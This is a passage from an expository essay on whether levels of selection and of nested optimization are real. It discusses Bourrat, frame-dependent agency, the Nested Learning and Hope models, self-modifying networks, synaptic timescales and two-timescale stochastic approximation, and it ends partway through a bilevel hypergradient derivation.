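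Over a short period the signs can differ. For example, each member of one group of ten might have three offspring, with the 30 offspring forming three groups of ten, while each member of another group of ten has four offspring, with the 40 offspring forming two groups of 20. The second group does better if we count individuals, and the first does better if we count groups, although the environment and the period are the same. By Bourrat's rule, this would prove that there are two levels of selection. But the example contains only one set of births, counted in two ways, so opposite signs seem to be weaker evidence than he claims.

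Matching the periods is ordinary experimental control, and it exposes a false contrast in the case of sex. But over long periods, matching them also guarantees that the levels agree whenever types keep to their own groups and group size stays bounded, regardless of why the groups succeed or fail. Agreement is inconclusive by Bourrat's own rule, so his case rests on the simplicity of having one process, and simplicity doesn't determine which level that process belongs to. Bourrat calls the selection of collectives a by-product of selection on individuals, but if both are descriptions of one process, neither is a by-product of the other.

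Mixed groups create a different difficulty. In the earlier example, a defector had one more offspring than a cooperator in the same group, but the group with more cooperators grew faster. Both differences appeared within a single generation, so unequal periods can't explain them. Across the whole population, cooperators averaged 3.4 offspring and defectors 2.6, which agrees with the comparison between groups.

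The result depends on whether an individual's neighbours count as part of its environment. If they do, we should compare individuals only within a group, and the signs are opposite. But the two groups then provide different environments, so Bourrat could say that the test's conditions aren't met. If neighbours don't count, we can compare all cooperators with all defectors, and the signs agree. The observer still has to make this choice after matching the periods.

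The same example shows that a reversal over time doesn't require a change in outside conditions. When the groups kept growing under constant rules, the overall share of cooperators rose for three generations and then fell. Only the make-up of the groups changed. This supports Bourrat's point that the direction of selection can depend on how long we watch, but not his explanation of why it does.

### Okasha and Waters on facts and conventions

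Bourrat's argument belongs to a wider dispute about whether levels of selection are facts. Waters (2010), in *Okasha's Unintended Argument for Toolbox Theorizing*, argues that Okasha's book undermines the claim that they are. Okasha began from the idea that the Price equation captures what is fundamental in all selection. But Waters observes that Okasha sometimes preferred contextual analysis to that equation, and that he also switched between MLS1, which counts the members a group produces, and MLS2, which counts its daughter groups. Even the Price equation has several versions that divide the causes differently. Waters holds that none is uniquely correct, and he recommends treating all these approaches as tools.

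In *Reply to Sober and Waters* (2010), Okasha agreed with many of his critics' points but remained a realist. Bourrat reports that Okasha still held that the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2 is fundamental and reflects two causal processes.

The experiments on bacterial mats give Okasha some support. Mats whose lineages never mixed evolved differently from mats whose cells competed during dispersal, even though the timescales were similar. The researchers produced this difference by changing how the population was organized, so choosing a different measuring period cannot remove it. Bourrat can still describe each treatment as one process of selection on cells in a structured population. The remaining dispute is whether a structure that changes the outcome should count as a level.

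Bourrat doesn't want biologists to abandon MLS2, because they can often count an organism's offspring but rarely know all the selection pressures on every cell over many generations. In 2008 the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, with Lewontin and the geneticist Marcus Feldman, questioned whether individual and group descriptions in MLS1 are equivalent. Bourrat acknowledges that if they were right, the choice of level may not be conventional after all, though unequal periods would still distort comparisons.

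He later moved closer to realism. In his 2021 book, the source of the striped zebra example, he argues that a genuine level corresponds to a functional unit.

Applied to nested optimizers, the 2015 argument covers fewer cases than its title suggests. It works for levels related as part and whole, since the extinction of a species consists of the deaths of its last members. A wasp's learning isn't part of natural selection in this sense. Learning affects the births and deaths that make up selection, but those births and deaths don't consist of episodes of learning, so measuring both processes over the same ten generations would not make them one.

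### Agency and reference frames

Whether a level is agentic may also depend on the observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) divide agency into four conditions, based largely on earlier work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others. They argue that judging each condition requires a prior choice. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
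|---|---|---|
| Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary runs | A stick may or may not count as part of the person using it |
| Source of action: the system originates what it does | Which causal variables to include | A wall falls when a wrecking ball hits it, but the energy came from the ball |
| Normativity: the system has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat stuck at 20° could count as having the goal of 20° |
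| Adaptivity: inputs influence outputs | Which changes in behaviour matter | A fixed rule may give different outputs for different inputs |

The four conditions aren't equally good evidence for the conclusion. Individuality may be weaker evidence than the others, because two observers who draw different boundaries may be talking about different systems, one with the stick and one without it. Abel and colleagues accept that individuality might differ from the other conditions in this way, and base their argument on all four together.

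Abel and colleagues' argument about goals starts from the fact that any behaviour fits at least one goal. If every possible outcome earns a reward of zero, for example, no action is better than any other, so everything the system does is optimal. Fitting a goal is therefore too weak a test of having one. This leaves open whether every stronger test is arbitrary. They mention several candidates, such as asking how useful a goal is for explaining the system.

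### How a fixed policy can count as a learner

Adaptivity has the most precise argument behind it, and it bears most directly on inner loops, which are supposed to adapt. The mathematics comes from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They treat an agent as a policy $\pi$ that gives the probability of each action after any history $h$ of past actions and observations. An observer then chooses a basis, which can be any non-empty set of policies. A "learning rule" $\sigma$ selects one member of the basis after each history. In slightly simplified notation, the basis generates the agent if some rule satisfies

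$$\pi(h)=b_{\sigma(h)}(h)$$

for every history that can occur, where $b_{\sigma(h)}$ is the base policy that the rule selects. The agent then behaves as if it were searching through the basis and switching from one policy to another.

Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that generate the agent without containing it. The proof works by constructing them. Imagine a wasp that always chooses yellow, whatever happens to her, and two base policies that each match her on alternate visits:

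| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wasp's choice | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| Base policy 1 | yellow | blue | yellow | blue |
| Base policy 2 | blue | yellow | blue | yellow |
| Policy the rule selects | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Relative to this basis, the wasp changes policy at every visit, although her choice never changes. An observer could also use three base policies that each match her on every third visit, or four that each match her on every fourth, and so on.

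A second result allows the opposite description, that an agent is fixed. An agent "reaches" a basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single base policy forever. Every agent reaches any basis that contains it. If the observer includes "always yellow" in the basis, the wasp counts as having stopped searching before her first visit. Even an agent that plainly learns can be described this way. Its whole way of responding to experience is itself a policy, so an observer can put that policy into the basis and call the agent fixed.

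Abel and colleagues define an agent as a continual learner relative to a basis if the basis generates the agent and the agent never reaches the basis. The wasp that always chooses yellow is a continual learner relative to the two alternating policies, but not relative to a basis that contains "always yellow".

"Learning" here means only switching. The rule in the table ignores what the wasp finds, and her results don't improve. An inner loop in a nested optimizer has to be a process of improvement, so anyone looking for one could reject this basis. To do so, they would have to make another choice, of how to measure improvement, but that choice would rule out many of the odder descriptions.

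### One recurrent network, several descriptions

The theorem has a practical use for recurrent networks, which are neural networks that carry an internal state from one step to the next:

$$s_t=F(s_{t-1},x_t;W)$$

$W$ is the set of weights, $x_t$ is the latest input, including any reward, and the state $s_t$ determines the next action. Suppose that training is over, so the weights are fixed, and the network has to choose repeatedly between two levers, only one of which pays. It tries the left lever first, stays with a lever that pays and switches away from one that doesn't. An observer could describe it in at least three ways:

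| Basis | The same lever always pays | The paying lever changes at random times |
|---|---|---|
| The network's whole policy | Fixed | Fixed |
| "Always left" and "always right" | Learns, then settles | Never stops learning |
| Two contrived policies, each matching the network at every other step | Never stops switching | Never stops switching |

All three observers would predict the same choices after the same rewards, and they would agree that the network would choose differently if the levers gave different rewards. They disagree only about which of these facts to call learning. The same goes for a language model's adaptation to its context, which we can describe as one fixed function of the text or as a series of changes in how the model responds.

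One way to choose between the bases is to compare how fast the network's variables change. The weights stay constant during the task, while the internal state may change at every step. If we froze the state at some moment, the network would keep pressing one lever, so this method gives "always left" and "always right" as the natural base policies. This makes the middle row less arbitrary than the last one.

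However, under this method, some simple reactions also count as learning. If we froze a thermostat's reading, the heating would stay on or stay off, so the thermostat would count as a learner that never stops switching between two policies. An observer can use a gap in rates to decide which variable to treat as the changing part of a system, but needs a further criterion to distinguish learning from a simple reaction.

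### How arbitrary is the choice?

Abel and colleagues (2023) anticipate the objection that a definition relative to a basis is empty. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning must rest on some arbitrary reference object. But they argue that in practice the choice isn't arbitrary, because the system's design and limits on memory and computation constrain it. For a neural network of a given size, the natural basis is the set of policies its weights can produce, and gradient descent is the rule that moves between them.

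An experiment by Abel and colleagues shows that, once an observer has chosen a sensible basis, the label "never stops learning" can describe something that affects performance. An agent moved around a grid that switched among ten layouts of walls and rewards with a probability of 0.001 at each step. The agent couldn't see which layout was in force. The basis contained simple policies that each follow one fixed table of estimated values and act at random 15% of the time. One version of the agent kept adjusting its estimates with a constant step size, while another gradually reduced its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that never stopped adjusting earned more. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising, since no single policy in the basis suits all ten layouts.

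The 2025 paper puts less weight on such constraints and repeatedly calls the observer's choices arbitrary. Abel and colleagues concede that its definitions and arguments are purely philosophical. They neither define a reference frame rigorously nor formally prove that agency depends on one, and they leave open how an observer should choose between frames. Velocity also depends on a reference frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Without similar rules for agency, we can't tell whether a disagreement between observers comes from a difference of frame or from a mistake.

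Other recent work on agency also bears on this gap. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) cites the claim about frames in passing, as one contribution to a growing literature. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that theorists who interpret a system from outside may get different results depending on the level of agency they assume. It treats this as a reason to seek a formal theory that covers all levels, from systems that merely look purposeful to those that philosophers discuss in connection with free will.

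*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that agency is relative to an observer's choices and tries to make those choices explicit. Before asking whether something is an agent, an observer must specify what counts as outside it, which large-scale states to treat as objects, and how the system maintains itself. The observer must also specify two time horizons, one for judging whether actions make a difference and one for judging whether the object stays stable. The paper denies that this is an arbitrary observer effect, because the choices help define a layer and comparisons hold only between systems judged by matching choices. Like Bourrat's demand for equal periods, this matching requirement prevents an observer from mistaking a change of horizon for a difference between systems, though neither requirement identifies the correct horizon.

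*A Matter of Time* (2026) looks for the relevant timescales in the organism instead. The structures that keep an organism going act, decay and get rebuilt at different characteristic rates. The paper uses these differences to distinguish autonomy (the rebuilding itself) from goal-directedness (maintenance biased towards staying viable) and agency (anticipating events and adjusting dealings with the environment accordingly). Biologists could test the theory by measuring such rates, and the rates of decay and repair wouldn't depend on anyone's choice of basis. An observer would still have to decide which structures to follow, and at what scale.

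## The view that learning systems form a continuum of rates

Biologists have to work with whatever rates of change they find, but engineers can choose them. Some machine-learning researchers have used this freedom to build systems that learn at many rates, or that rewrite their own weights. Their work suggests an argument against sharp levels, with three premises:

- Designers can space the rates in a learning system as closely as they like, and the mathematics of learning sets no gap at which one level becomes two.
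- Training a model and using it are the same kind of process, running at different rates.
- A learning system can alter every part of itself, so it needs no separate outer loop.

If these claims are true, the number of levels in a learning system depends on where a designer set the rates or where an observer drew the lines between levels, not on anything that learning requires. The argument is compatible with wide gaps between rates in particular systems. Some researchers whose work supports the argument don't go this far. Behrouz and colleagues, for instance, write about levels throughout and recommend adding more.

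### A model and its training as one system

Behrouz and colleagues' approach, Nested Learning, treats a model and its training procedure as a single set of optimization problems, each with its own parameters, objective and stream of data. They describe almost every part of the system as an associative memory, which stores contents ("values") under labels ("keys").

Linear attention, a component of some language models, is a simple case. As the model reads, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and adds their product to a table of numbers $M$:

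$$M_t=M_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

To look something up, the model multiplies the table by a query. If it stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under the key (0, 1), the table becomes (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. Storing a pair this way is also one step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1, on the loss $-v_t\cdot(Mk_t)$, which falls as the table returns more of the stored value. The model therefore runs gradient descent on the table as it processes tokens, even though its weights stay the same. An outer loop changes the weights that turn tokens into keys and values, but only during training.

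To put such problems in order, Behrouz and colleagues count updates. Their unit of time is one update step on one data point, and a component's update frequency $f$ is the number of times it changes in that unit. Component A is faster than component B if either of these holds:

- $f_A>f_B$.
- $f_A=f_B$, but computing B's state at time $t$ requires A's state at time $t$.

Two components share a level if neither is faster than the other. During training on sequences of 1,000 tokens, the table in the example changes 1,000 times for each change in the weights, so the two are clearly on different levels.

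### Momentum as an inner learner

The rule for ties matters because it creates levels without any difference in frequency. Most training procedures add momentum to gradient descent, so that each step depends on recent gradients as well as the latest one:

$$m_{t+1}=\alpha m_t-\eta g_t,\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t+m_{t+1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the latest gradient, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly older gradients fade. With the common setting of $\alpha = 0.9$, gradients more than about 43 steps old make up about 1% of the momentum.

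Behrouz and colleagues point out that the momentum update has the form of gradient descent on the loss $m\cdot g_t$, plus a penalty on large values of $m$ when $\alpha$ is below 1. The momentum and the weights both change once per step, but computing the new weights requires the new momentum, so the momentum is faster by the rule for ties. Gradient descent with momentum therefore has two levels, although it looks like one process.

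These levels differ from those in the timescale view because the momentum and the weights update equally often. The momentum may still settle much sooner than the weights, but that is a difference in effective rate. The levels also differ from the usual inner and outer loops, because the weights use the momentum but nothing changes how the momentum learns if the results are poor.

In the conference version of their paper, Behrouz and colleagues wrote that gradient descent with momentum "is indeed" a two-level optimization process. The longer version says, more accurately, that it "can be viewed as" a two-level procedure. A footnote there distinguishes this from classical multi-level optimization, in which the problems themselves form a hierarchy.

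Another difficulty is that many processes have the form of gradient descent. Any variable that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a target at each step is descending its squared distance from the target. The temperatures in Simon's heated building behave similarly, because heat flow steadily reduces the squared differences between neighbouring cubicles. Describing something as an optimization problem with its own frequency therefore sorts variables by rate, but doesn't show that any of them is a process of improvement.

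### Training and use

A Transformer, the usual design for language models, alternates between attention and feed-forward blocks. Attention combines information from different tokens, while feed-forward blocks process each token separately and store much of what the model learned in training. Behrouz and colleagues assign attention an infinite update frequency and a trained model's feed-forward blocks a frequency of 0.

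The zero is straightforward, since nobody updates those blocks after training. The infinity comes from treating attention as the complete solution of a small problem. For a query $q$, attention returns the $M$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i s(k_i,q)\,\lVert v_i-M\rVert^2$$

where $s(k_i,q)$ measures how well key $i$ matches the query. The answer is a weighted average of the stored values, and attention calculates it outright instead of approaching it in steps. But if we simply count updates, as the definition requires, a component that recalculates its answer once per token has a finite frequency. "Infinity" seems to mean that attention fully solves its problem each time, which is a different property from updating often.

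Behrouz and colleagues describe the main phase of training as in-context learning in which the context is the whole training set. They attribute the usual distinction between training and use to a decision to stop passing what the fast parts learn to the slow ones. They also say that in-context learning follows directly from having several levels, but accept that it works well only if the slow level is well trained. Otherwise, the context may contain too little data for the fast parts to learn from.

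This is the best support for the premise that training and use are the same kind of process, but the feature they share is a mathematical form that also describes a cooling room. The ordinary Transformer is also a poor example of a continuum, because one component has a rate of 0, another has an infinite rate, and none has a rate in between.

Behrouz and colleagues took the idea of ordering components by frequency from brain waves. These range from slow delta and theta waves, at 0.5 to 8 cycles per second, through beta waves at 13 to 30, to gamma waves at 30 to 150. A wave's frequency reflects how often groups of brain cells become active together, not how often the connections between them change, so the comparison is only weak evidence about rates of learning.

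### A memory with as many rates as the designer likes

Behrouz and colleagues propose a "continuum memory system" to fill the range of update rates between 0 and infinity. It replaces a single feed-forward block with several, each updating at its own interval. A block with an interval of $C$ tokens adds up the corrections from $C$ tokens, then makes one update. Over 4,096 tokens, blocks with intervals of 16, 128 and 1,024 would make 256, 32 and 4 updates.

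The aim is to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. When a fast block loses knowledge, a slower block may still have it. Training also links the blocks' starting states, so the lost knowledge can return to the fast block.

The proposal doesn't limit the number of blocks or the spacing between them. A designer could use seven blocks with intervals of 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 1,024, or two blocks with intervals of 16 and 17. The ordering rule puts any two blocks with different frequencies on different levels, so it separates blocks at 16 and 17 just as it would separate blocks at 16 and a million. "Level" here means a place in an order, and doesn't imply that a fast component settles before a slow one moves.

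The memory system is good evidence for the premise that designers can choose any spacing. It is also consistent with the timescale view, under which the system would have fewer levels. In the two-variable example from singular perturbation theory, a ratio of two was too small to give separate fast and slow modes.

Frequency and nesting also come apart in this design, which has three versions:

| Version | How the blocks connect | What sets a block's starting state |
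|---|---|---|
| Nested | Each block resets when its stretch of text ends | The next slower level |
| Sequential | Each block's output is the next block's input | The slowest level, for all blocks |
| Independent | The blocks work side by side, and the model combines their outputs | The slowest level, for all blocks |

The nested version is the only one in which each level shapes how the next one learns by evaluating its results. In the other two, a single outer loop shapes all the blocks, so a model with five update frequencies may have only two levels of nesting.

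### Hope and its results

Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope to test these ideas. It combines the continuum memory system with a modified form of Titans, an earlier design whose memory learns while the model reads. In Hope, the parts that produce keys, values, learning rates and forgetting rates also change during reading, and they generate their own training targets. The part that produces queries stays fixed. Gradient descent sets the starting state of every changing part, so Hope still has an outer loop.

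The table compares Hope with Titans and a Transformer. The first two rows are for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower means better prediction) | 17.92 | 15.60 | 14.39 |
| Average accuracy on eight language and common-sense tests | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Recall of facts from web pages | 71.4 | 60.8 | 65.9 |
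| Finding the right item among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

Hope predicts text better than the other two, but the Transformer is better at retrieving exact details from its context, because attention keeps every token available. On BABILong, which scatters facts through very long texts, Hope performed well up to 10 million tokens, whereas Titans declined quickly after one million. Large models such as GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but unlike Hope and Titans, they had no special training for the test.

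Other tests come closer to isolating the memory system. In one, Behrouz and colleagues had models learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in their context, then translate phrases into English. An ordinary model did far worse than when it learned each language separately. A version of Hope with three extra memory levels almost matched the ordinary model's separate scores. Hope versions of two Llama 3 models also beat three other methods at learning new categories of text in succession.

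The memory system has a small effect on tasks that need less continual learning. Behrouz and colleagues built a version of Hope that keeps ordinary attention, so it differs from a Transformer mainly in having the memory system. On the simplest retrieval task, this version scored 100 at all three text lengths, while the Transformer scored between 76 and 89. In the other 15 comparisons, the two were never more than 3.3 points apart, and Hope's average advantage was about 0.35 points. Removing the memory system from the full Hope raised perplexity from 12.24 to 13.04 and cut average accuracy from 58.1% to 57.3%. Holding the part that produces values fixed had a larger effect, raising perplexity to 13.90 and cutting accuracy to 55.1%.

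They also applied the idea to training itself, with an optimizer called M3 that updates one momentum at every step and another at longer intervals. In an image-recognition task, M3 reached lower losses than two widely used optimizers, AdamW and Muon, but ran more slowly than Muon.

The team that designed Hope produced all of these results, which show that a model with intermediate rates can work and may forget less. Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not solved in general. The results also don't show that closely spaced rates are better than widely spaced ones. Testing that would require keeping the number of adaptable blocks fixed and varying only the spacing.

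Behrouz and colleagues' result on the slowest block is hard to interpret. They report that performance falls as the "lowest frequency" rises, but they also describe a setting of 2K as needing much less compute than one of 512, which makes sense only if the numbers are intervals between updates. In that case, performance seems to fall as the block updates less often.

### Networks that rewrite themselves

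Designing an outer loop by hand seems to start a regress, because a further process could improve the design of the loop that improves the learner, and so on. In 1993 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network that could contain the whole regress. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) explain in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that every weight in this network has an address, which the network's outputs can select to read or overwrite the weight. The same weights then determine how the network acts, how it changes, and how it changes its way of changing.

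A practical obstacle is that a network has far more weights than signals. A layer that connects 32 units to 32 others has 1,024 weights, so it can't give each weight a separate signal. One solution is to produce two lists of 32 numbers and multiply every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives 1,024 changes. Kirsch and Schmidhuber use an update of this kind, adapted from *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022). Without the functions that keep the numbers within limits, it is

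$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\bar v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The old weights $W_{t-1}$ produce everything on the right: the key $k_t$, the value $\bar v_t$ that the network currently returns for that key, the value $v_t$ that will replace it, and the learning rate $\beta_t$. They also produce the network's action.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that anything such a network can do, a fixed-weight network with enough memory can also do. The fixed network can keep the other's weights in its memory and carry out the same calculations, so a system's behaviour doesn't determine which of its numbers are weights and which are memory. This result supports the premise that training and use are the same kind of process better than momentum does, because it concerns what the two kinds of network can do.

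But both kinds of network need starting values. If gradient descent supplies them, as it does in Hope, an outer loop remains. Kirsch and Schmidhuber try to do without one by using a method called fitness monotonic execution:

1. Put a network with random weights into a store.
2. Pick a network from the store, favouring those with higher average reward.
3. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it acts and rewrites its own weights.
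4. Add the altered network to the store, and return to step 2.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared their self-modifying networks with hill climbing, which chooses among networks in a similar way but alters them with random noise. The first task was to choose between two levers, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. Both methods solved it, and the self-modifying network needed about 40 rounds. The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The self-modifying networks improved faster, and the best kept the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that their method selected for good ways of self-modification as well as good behaviour.

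In a third experiment, the lever that gave the reward changed at random times. The networks learned to switch levers if they received the reward as an input, but not otherwise.

Much of the selection still happens outside the network. The researchers chose the reward, the rule for picking networks, the length of each run, the size of the store and the network's architecture. Kirsch and Schmidhuber acknowledge that it is an open question whether their method is a minimal meta-optimizer after all. They argue that it is not, because an optimizer normally prescribes how to change a solution, whereas here each network makes its own changes.

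The stored networks come close to meeting Lewontin's conditions for units of selection. They vary, each altered network starts from its parent's weights, and successful networks leave more descendants. If the interpretation of the pole-balancing result is right, selection also improves how the networks learn, as it did in the experiment that bred wasps for better learning, and is therefore an outer loop in the full sense. It is also slow, because it happens once every 1,000 steps, while the weights can change at every step.

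Kirsch and Schmidhuber have therefore removed the outer loop's formula for producing variants, though the loop still selects among them. The success-story algorithm of 1997, an older relative of the method, is similar in this respect. It keeps a single history of changes and undoes recent ones when the average reward falls.

The remaining selection seems hard to remove. A network with random weights has no tendency to improve itself, so something has to favour the changes that help. A network might eventually learn to evaluate its own changes, but it would need outside selection until it could do so well enough. These experiments support the claim that a system can change all its own weights, but not the further claim that it needs no separate outer loop.

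### Synapses with many timescales

Intermediate rates also occur in nature. Gastaldi, Muscinelli and Gerstner (2019), in *Optimal Stimulation Protocol in a Bistable Synaptic Consolidation Model*, describe how a synapse's strength changes over seconds when a change begins, over minutes in an early phase, and over hours and days as the change becomes lasting. With a model that had only two timescales, they could show that the timing of repeated stimulation affects whether a change lasts.

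Having many timescales can help a synapse form memories quickly and lose them slowly. In *Complex synapses as efficient memory systems*, Benna and Fusi (2015) modelled synapses that combine interacting processes with different timescales. In their model, the number of memories a network can store grows almost in proportion to its number of synapses. In earlier models it grew only with the square root, so 100 times as many synapses could store just ten times as many memories. In the fuller model that Benna and Fusi published in 2016, each synapse is a chain of variables, like beakers of liquid joined by pipes. Each variable changes more slowly than the one before it, and neighbouring variables influence each other.

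In this model, a memory's strength falls roughly as one over the square root of its age, so the fading has no typical timescale. But a handful of distinct processes can also produce such a smooth curve. Suppose six processes have timescales of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and each contributes in proportion to one over the square root of its timescale. The table gives a memory's strength as a percentage of its strength at age 1.

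| Age of memory | Six processes together | One over the square root of age | One process with timescale 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 31% | 32% | 91% |
| 100 | 9.8% | 10% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.005% |

A memory can appear to fade along a continuum even when each process behind it is ten times slower than the one before. Smooth behaviour is therefore poor evidence against gaps between the rates, and a biologist would have to measure the processes themselves to find out whether there are any.

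Many rates can also come in distinct stages. *Efficient Partitioning of Memory Systems and Its Importance for Memory Consolidation* (Roxin and Fusi, 2013) models a memory divided into regions, ordered from easy to hard to change, with information passing from each region to the next. Memory lifetime improved in proportion to the number of regions. The model closely resembles the continuum memory system, with parts of a brain in place of feed-forward blocks.

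Tetzlaff, Kolodziejski and colleagues (2013) found in *Synaptic scaling enables dynamically distinct short- and long-term memory formation* that a sharper division can arise without a designer. Their simulated network combined fast changes in individual synapses with synaptic scaling, a slow process that keeps overall activity steady. Together, these processes separated the synapses that kept a memory from those that lost it. The short-term and long-term stores therefore resulted from how the network worked, even though they shared a circuit.

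These models support the continuum argument's premise about the spacing of rates and extend it from engineering to biology. They don't bear on whether a learner needs an outer loop. A slow process in a synapse preserves what faster processes pass to it, but it doesn't change those processes according to how well they learned. In a wasp, natural selection would still make those changes, however many rates her synapses had.

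## Whether nested optimization needs separated step sizes

Many training methods adjust two coupled quantities at once, each with a step size that the designer chooses. If these methods worked only when one quantity moved far more slowly than the other, that would strongly support the timescale view, because nested optimizers would need the gap that is supposed to divide them into levels. Early convergence proofs assumed this gap and required it to widen without limit. Since about 2020, researchers have proved convergence without the gap for several well-behaved kinds of problem.

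### The two-timescale recursion

Stochastic approximation solves an equation from noisy measurements by taking many small steps, so that the noise averages out. Gradient descent on randomly chosen data is an example. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed a version with two coupled quantities by relating it to a singularly perturbed differential equation. With $x$ as the fast quantity and $y$ as the slow one, the recursion is

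$$x_{n+1}=x_n+a_n\,[f(x_n,y_n)+M_{n+1}],\qquad y_{n+1}=y_n+b_n\,[g(x_n,y_n)+M'_{n+1}]$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ give the average direction of each step, $M$ and $M'$ are noise, and $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the step sizes. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the assumptions behind the 1997 result:

- $f$ and $g$ never change faster than in proportion to a change in $x$ or $y$.
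- The noise averages zero given the past, and its variance stays within a bound that depends on the size of $x$ and $y$.
- Each series of step sizes has an infinite sum, so the process can travel any distance, but the squares have a finite sum, so the noise dies away.
- $b_n/a_n$ goes to 0.
- $x$ and $y$ stay bounded.
- For each fixed $y$, the fast quantity has a single stable resting point $x^*(y)$, which varies smoothly enough with $y$. With $x$ at that point, the slow quantity also has a single resting point $y^*$, which it reaches from any start.

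Under these conditions, the pair converges to $(x^*(y^*),\,y^*)$ with probability 1.

In singular perturbation theory, ε is a fixed small number, but here the corresponding ratio $b_n/a_n$ keeps shrinking. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2020), for instance, uses fast steps that shrink like $n^{-2/3}$ and slow steps that shrink like $1/n$. If both start at the same size, the ratio is 0.1 after 1,000 steps and 0.01 after a million.

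Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, explain that using two step sizes lets the slow and fast quantities both move all the time. The alternative is to hold the slow quantity still until the fast one has nearly settled, move the slow one once, and repeat, but the waits have to keep getting longer. How small the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one must be depends on $f$ and $g$, which the user usually doesn't know, so they call a ratio that goes to zero a "safe choice".

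### How much separation is enough

A small example shows what the safe choice protects against. Let

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=a\,(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=b\,(2y-3x)$$

If $x$ is fast, it settles at $y$, and the reduced model $dy/dt=-b\,y$ converges to zero. If the two speeds are equal, $x$ and $y$ spiral outwards. The system converges only when $a>2b$, so it needs some separation, but any ratio of speeds above two is enough.

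Vidyasagar (2026) states in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* that ordinary stochastic approximation with one step size can solve the coupled equations when they are stable with both quantities running at the same speed. Two step sizes matter when the equations become stable only if one quantity runs faster.

Vidyasagar's own theorem shows that the limiting condition may require little in practice. If the system is stable for every small enough ε, the mean squared error shrinks almost as fast as $1/t$, where the best earlier bound for the unmodified method was $t^{-2/3}$. The slow steps shrink like $1/t$ and the fast steps like $t^{-(1-\Delta)}$, where $\Delta$ can be any small positive number. If $\Delta=0.01$ and both step sizes start equal, the ratio of slow to fast step sizes is still 0.87 after a million steps, and it takes $10^{100}$ steps to reach 0.1. Two quantities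 can therefore have separate timescales under the theorem even when no real training run would show a gap between them.

This guarantee is also of little use to someone whose system needs the gap. With these step sizes, the spiralling example would have to run for about $10^{30}$ steps before the ratio fell below one half. In a finite run, only the ratio during that run matters, and designers have to find a good one by analysis or trial and error.

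### Actor and critic

Actor-critic learning is the best-known use of the recursion. The actor is a policy, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect from each state if it keeps following that policy. After each action, the algorithm compares the outcome with the estimate:

$$e=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the critic's estimates for the old and new states, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If $V(s)=5$, $r=1$, $V(s')=6$ and $\gamma=0.9$, then $e=1.4$. The critic's estimate for the old state goes up, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action.

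Borkar and Konda (1997), in *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation*, fitted the actor-critic method into the two-timescale framework. The critic normally takes larger steps than the actor, because its estimates apply to a particular policy. Suppose an agent in a maze can turn left at a fork and then open one of two boxes. The value of turning left depends on which box the agent usually opens. If the actor learns to open the better box before the critic's estimates catch up, the agent will keep undervaluing the left turn for a while.

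Vidyasagar cites actor-critic learning as a case where the equations are unstable when all quantities update at the same speed but stable when one updates fast enough. Later proofs of convergence with proportional step sizes don't necessarily contradict this, since the ratio between the step sizes can be fixed and still be small.

### Bilevel problems and the hypergradient

A bilevel problem writes the nesting into the definition of the task:

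$$\min_{\lambda}\ F(\lambda,w^*(\lambda)),\qquad w^*(\lambda)=\arg\min_{w}\ G(\lambda,w)$$

The inner loop adjusts $w$ to minimize $G$ while $\lambda$ stays fixed. The outer loop adjusts $\lambda$ so that the resulting $w$ gives a low value of $F$. In a typical application, $w$ is a model's weights, $\lambda$ sets the penalties on large weights, $G$ is the penalized loss on training data, and $F$ is the loss on data held back from training.

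To improve $\lambda$ by gradient descent, the outer loop needs the total effect of $\lambda$ on $F$, including the effect that passes through $w^*$. The implicit function theorem supplies it. At the inner solution the slope of $G$ is zero:

$$\nabla_w G(\lambda,w^*(\lambda))=0$$

This holds for every $\lambda$, so the left side doesn't change as $\lambda$ changes. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives

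$$\nabla^2_{w\lambda}G+\nabla^2_{ww}G\,\frac{dw^*}{d\lambda}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw^*}{d\lambda}=-\big[\nabla^2_{ww}G\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{w\lambda}G$$

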